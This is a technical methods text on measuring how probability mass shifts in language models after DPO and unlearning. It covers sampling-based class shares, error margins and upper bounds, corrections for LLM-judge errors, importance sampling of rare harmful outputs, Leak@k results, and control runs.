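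A model can still produce a forgotten answer when an early token of that answer has a low probability. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, asked an unlearned model what a practical driving test costs in Northern Ireland. In the samples that revealed the forgotten answer, £45.50, the model gave "4" a probability of only 0.18 after the pound sign. After that digit, the probability of later tokens rose to as much as 0.86.

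### Why fixed responses leave the mass unexplained

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, too many to list. Any single long response also holds almost no mass. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO experiment, the log-probability of the greedy tokens rose from −113 to −63. A fixed response with the same rise would become $5 \times 10^{21}$ times as likely, but its probability would go from about $10^{-49}$ to still less than $10^{-27}$.

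A fall in the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses therefore doesn't show where the mass went, or even that a noticeable amount of it moved. The pair's total probability, tracked in the BDPO paper, has the same limitation.

Short openings do hold measurable mass. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use this in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* to compute a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful response. They define harm so that a response that has become harmful stays harmful whatever follows. All the probability of a harmful opening therefore counts as harmful, and adding up the probabilities of the separate harmful openings found so far gives the bound. They steer the search for these openings towards harmful text. A poor search weakens the bound but doesn't invalidate it, provided the classifier labels the text correctly.

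However, two such lower bounds can't show whether the true rate rose or fell. If the lower bound is 0.5 percent before training and 2 percent after, the true rate could still have fallen from 10 percent to 3 percent.

### Sampling responses and sorting them

To estimate how probability mass moved between kinds of response, a researcher can draw the same number of samples from the model before and after training, using the same prompts. The researcher then sorts the samples into classes that cover everything the model might write, such as refusal, compliance, paraphrase of the target, false answer, gibberish and "other". The share of samples in each class estimates that class's probability mass, and the changes in the shares sum to zero.

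The samples should come from the model's own distribution, which means a temperature of 1 and no cut-off for unlikely tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, so it gives only one response per prompt and can't be used to estimate what share of responses are of a given kind.

Here is a made-up case with 300 samples per model, all for one dangerous request. The last column gives the 95 percent margin of error for the change.

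| Class | Before | After | Change in points | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 75% | 50% | −25 | ±7.5 |
| Compliance | 22% | 42% | +20 | ±7.3 |
| Gibberish | 0% | 4% | +4 | ±2.2 |
| Other | 3% | 4% | +1 | ±2.9 |

For shares $s_0$ and $s_1$ and $n$ samples per model, the margin is

$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{s_0(1-s_0) + s_1(1-s_1)}{n}}.$$

Halving the sampling error takes four times as many samples. To measure a change in a frequency near 30 percent to within two percentage points, a researcher would need about 4,000 samples from each model.

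The formula breaks down when a class never appears, since it would then give a margin of zero. If harmful responses have probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ samples is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound at 95 percent confidence:

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 300 samples the bound is 0.99 percent, so a clean result rules out only rates much above 1 percent. A model that complies once in 200 tries would still produce a clean result 22 percent of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean samples.

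These figures assume independent samples from one prompt. Six samples from each of 50 prompts may carry much less information about prompts in general than 300 independent samples would. If the model always refuses some prompts and never refuses the others, the effective sample size is 50. The error should be estimated from the variation between prompts. Using the same prompts for both models helps because the models can then be compared on each prompt.

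### Errors in the labels

Sorting thousands of responses usually requires a second language model as a judge, and its mistakes can exceed the sampling error. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the relation between the judged share $s$ and the true share $\theta$:

$$s = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

Here $q_1$ is the sensitivity, the fraction of members of a class that the judge labels as members, and $q_0$ is the specificity, the fraction of non-members that it labels as non-members. Suppose 1 percent of responses are harmful, the sensitivity is 0.90 and the specificity is 0.98. The judge then flags 2.9 percent of responses as harmful, and most of those are harmless. Solving the equation for $\theta$ recovers the true share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both error rates from responses that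 people have also labelled, and including the uncertainty of those estimates in the confidence interval.

Negative gradients are a particular problem for this correction because they can change the kind of text the judge labels. Suppose the true share of refusals falls from 80 to 76 percent. Before training, the judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.95. Afterwards, its sensitivity is unchanged, but the model writes some garbled text and the judge mistakes 30 percent of non-refusals for refusals. The judged share rises from 77.0 to 79.4 percent, although the true share fell by 4 points. Correcting both figures with the error rates from before training increases the apparent rise from 2.4 to 2.7 points.

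A real judge's error rates can differ between models. On biology questions, Fiedler measured a judge's quality as $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is zero for a judge that does no better than chance. The judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's, and applying shared error rates to both models reversed the sign of the difference between them. People should therefore label some responses from both the original and the trained model.

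### Harmful responses that rarely appear

Even a small gain in harmful mass matters for a model that answers millions of requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 percent.

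Counts of this kind are very sensitive to the judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, then 63 percent of perfectly safe requests would still show at least one "harmful" answer. The rate per sample is less fragile, and Angell and colleagues estimate it with importance sampling. They steer the model's internal activations to make harmful answers common, sample from the steered model $q$, and reweight each response $y_i$ by its probability under the target model $\pi$:

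$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i).$$

The label $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. A harmful response that the steered model produces 100 times as often as the target model counts as one hundredth of a response. With 500 samples, the method could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000, and it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. It works poorly if the target model's harmful answers are mostly of a kind that the steered model seldom produces. This is a risk after training with a negative gradient, which can move probability mass to unusual text.

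### Leaks over repeated attempts

For unlearning, Reisizadeh and colleagues measure the chance that someone who asks $k$ times gets the forgotten answer at least once. More generally, their Leak@k score is the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ responses. They draw $n = 200$ samples per question. If $c$ of them leak, the estimate for that question is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

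With 4 leaks among the 200 samples, Leak@1 is 2 percent, Leak@8 is 15 percent and Leak@128 is 98 percent. Leak@128 is very noisy for a single question, because it would be 64 percent with one leak and zero with none. Averaging over TOFU's 400 forget questions removes most of the noise. Across 25 repeated measurements of one model, the standard deviation was 0.001 at $k=1$ and 0.007 at $k=128$.

The table gives their results for Llama 3.2 1B on the task of forgetting 10 percent of TOFU. A classifier labeled each response by whether it implied the correct answer.

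| Model | Leak@1 | Leak@8 | Leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.149 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting. The second row, which shows the retrained model, weakens that conclusion considerably. That model never saw the forgotten authors, so its 0.622 must come from lucky guesses or classifier errors. NPO leaks 0.04 more than the retrained model at one attempt and 0.12 more at 128, and BLUR-NPO leaks less than the retrained model. On news articles from MUSE, a retrained model also correctly guessed within 64 attempts that bus route 669 would replace route 666.

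RULE, the researchers' own method, samples answers during training and adds those that leak to the forget set. Its score is low partly because it was trained against this kind of measurement. The score is also far below the retrained model's, so RULE has suppressed correct guesses as well as memories.

An average over samples can hide changes on individual questions. The NPO model leaked on 19 percent of questions under greedy decoding, close to its average leak rate of 20.5 percent with sampling. However, questions that didn't leak under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7 percent of samples, and those that did leak under greedy decoding leaked in only 62.4 percent. Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. When the researchers sampled only from the few most likely tokens that together hold 20 percent of the mass, leakage on TOFU hardly grew with more attempts.

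### Upper bounds on leakage

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, ask how high the leak rate could be, given the samples. For a leak that either happens or doesn't, they use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which reduces to the earlier formula when no sample leaks. For a score between 0 and 1, such as word overlap, they bound the chance of exceeding a threshold $x$ by

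$$1 - F_n(x) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

where $F_n(x)$ is the fraction of samples that score at most $x$, and $1-\alpha$ is the confidence level. This holds for every threshold at once, and the price is a looser bound. If none of 1,024 samples exceeds the threshold, the general bound at 95 percent confidence is 3.8 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for the yes-or-no version.

Researchers tested a Llama-2 model that another group had trained to forget Harry Potter. Under greedy decoding, the model appeared to have forgotten completely, but for 38 percent of the questions the upper bound on leakage was above 10 percent. This doesn't mean the model leaks that often, because the bound can also be high when there are too few samples. With 28 samples, it would exceed 10 percent even if none of them leaked.

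These guarantees apply to fixed prompts. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that NPO removed 71.9 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on direct questions but only 26.8 percent on one type of indirect question about the same facts.

### Tracking several types of answer

Sampling can be expensive to repeat throughout a run, so it is useful to follow a few well-chosen responses in between. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, offer a good template. They trained Mistral-7B on school science questions and measured the log-probability per character of four types of answer to questions outside the training set:

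- the correct answer;
- the most likely of the incorrect options;
- an irrelevant answer, taken from another question in the same benchmark;
- unrelated text from a different benchmark.

These types are increasingly far from the correct answer, so comparing them can distinguish a shift to near misses from a general loss of fluent text. The researchers also trained one copy of the model only on correct answers and another only on incorrect ones, which separates the effects of the two kinds of answer.

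The first copy made correct answers more likely and irrelevant ones less likely, but barely lowered the probability of incorrect options. The second copy made incorrect options much more likely and irrelevant answers somewhat more likely. It also made correct answers less likely, although it had never trained on one. Both copies made unrelated text less likely.

Hamdan and Yuret trained the second copy to write wrong answers rather than giving it a negative gradient. They then scored each option by subtracting the second copy's log-probability from the first's. This likelihood-ratio model, Likra, raised accuracy from 60.0 to 81.2 percent, compared with 66.3 percent for training on correct answers alone. But these scores aren't probabilities, and across all responses they don't have to sum to a fixed total. The study therefore shows how to track answer types, but not where a negative update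 on a single model would send its mass.

### What each instrument misses

The cheaper instruments can show that something has changed, but none of them identifies the destination by itself.

| Instrument | What it measures | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen and rejected curves | Log-probabilities of the training pair | Almost none during training | Every other response |
| Probe responses | Log-probabilities of prepared texts | Preparing the texts, then one pass over each | Any kind of text that nobody prepared |
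| Greedy-token confidence | How peaked the model is along a fixed text | One pass | What the model would write freely |
| Entropy | How widely the mass is spread | One pass | Which outputs hold it |
| Overlap scores | Words shared with a reference answer | Sampling | Meaning |
| Model judge | The class of each sampled response | Sampling, a second model and human labels | Rare responses, and its own errors |
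| CHES score | How alike the model represents a pair | One pass before training | The actual outcome |

Entropy is the easiest measure to misread. A model that gives "No" 0.9 and "Yes" 0.1 has the same entropy as one with the two probabilities swapped. Low entropy also doesn't show that a model has forgotten something. Scholten and colleagues proposed adding an entropy penalty to NPO to reduce leaks in sampling. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested the combination on TOFU and found a Leak@128 of 0.764, slightly above the 0.745 for NPO alone.

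Overlap scores can miss a leak, as with the paraphrases that Li and colleagues found, and they can also be high when the answer is wrong. In an example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, a model wrote that an author "predominantly writes in the genre of fantasy". The overlap was 0.8, although the true genre was historical fiction. Gibberish scores low on both overlap and leakage, so it needs a separate class.

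Dorna and colleagues tested unlearning metrics on 30 models that had learned the target facts and 30 that hadn't. They computed how often a metric ranks a random model from the first group above one from the second, where 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.79 for word overlap, 0.82 for the probability of the original answer, 0.92 for extraction strength and 0.95 for the truth ratio. The probability of a paraphrased answer did worst, at 0.71, so scoring one rewording is a poor way to catch paraphrases.

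The newer *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) uses the same design to compare 20 metrics and ranks its own score first. Both comparisons test how well metrics detect whether a model still has the knowledge. A metric could do this perfectly and still not distinguish a refusal from an invented fact.

### Controls that isolate the negative term

Comparing a model before and after DPO shows only the combined effect of the positive and negative terms in the loss. The most useful control is a second run on the same prompts that keeps the positive examples and drops the negative ones. Suppose refusals fall from 75 to 50 percent in the full run and from 75 to 72 percent in the positive-only run. The negative term, including its interaction with the positive one, then accounts for 22 of the 25 points. Ren and Sutherland had such a control because they scored the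 same probes during ordinary fine-tuning.

Removing the rejected response from DPO also changes how strongly the loss pushes on the chosen one, because that push depends on the margin between them. A researcher can avoid this by recording the strength of the push throughout the full run and reusing those values. For a single update, it is cleaner to apply the positive half of the gradient to one copy of the model and the negative half to another. The two effects on the log-probabilities add up to the effect of the whole update when the steps are small and use plain gradient descent, but generally not with AdamW, which rescales each gradient.

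Other controls rule out other explanations:

- **A negative-only run** shows what the downward push does when nothing offsets it, although the model may collapse sooner than it would in the full run.
- **A substitute target** of similar length and starting probability, taken from an unrelated prompt, shows how much of the change would follow from suppressing any text.
- **A second batch from the original model** should give the same class shares as the first. Any difference between the batches is sampling error or inconsistent labelling.
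- **A retrained model**, where one is affordable, shows how often a model without the forgotten data gives the right answer anyway.

Runs with different losses are easier to compare when the suppressed responses have lost the same amount of log-probability in each run. After the same number of steps, one run may have suppressed those responses more than the other.

### A measurement sequence for one training run

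1. Before training, choose prompts from the training set, new prompts of the same kind, indirect versions and unrelated prompts. Decide on the classes, and name any in which a single response would do harm.
2. Save the full next-token distribution at the first position of the response and at the position where the chosen and rejected responses diverge.
3. Draw the first samples from the original model. For a small model this is cheap. On TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues needed about 10 minutes to generate 80,000 responses and 30 minutes to score them.
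4. During training, log the chosen and rejected responses, a few probes of different types and the entropy. Ren and Sutherland scored their probes every 25 updates. If both responses fall together or the entropy changes abruptly, sample from that checkpoint.
5. After training, repeat the token account and draw the same number of samples. Mix them with the first batch, so that whoever labels them can't tell which model wrote which, and check part of each batch by hand.
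6. Repeat the measurement on the positive-only run and compare the changes in class shares, with their margins.
7. For each harmful class with few or no samples, report an upper bound, and use importance sampling if that bound is too high to be useful.
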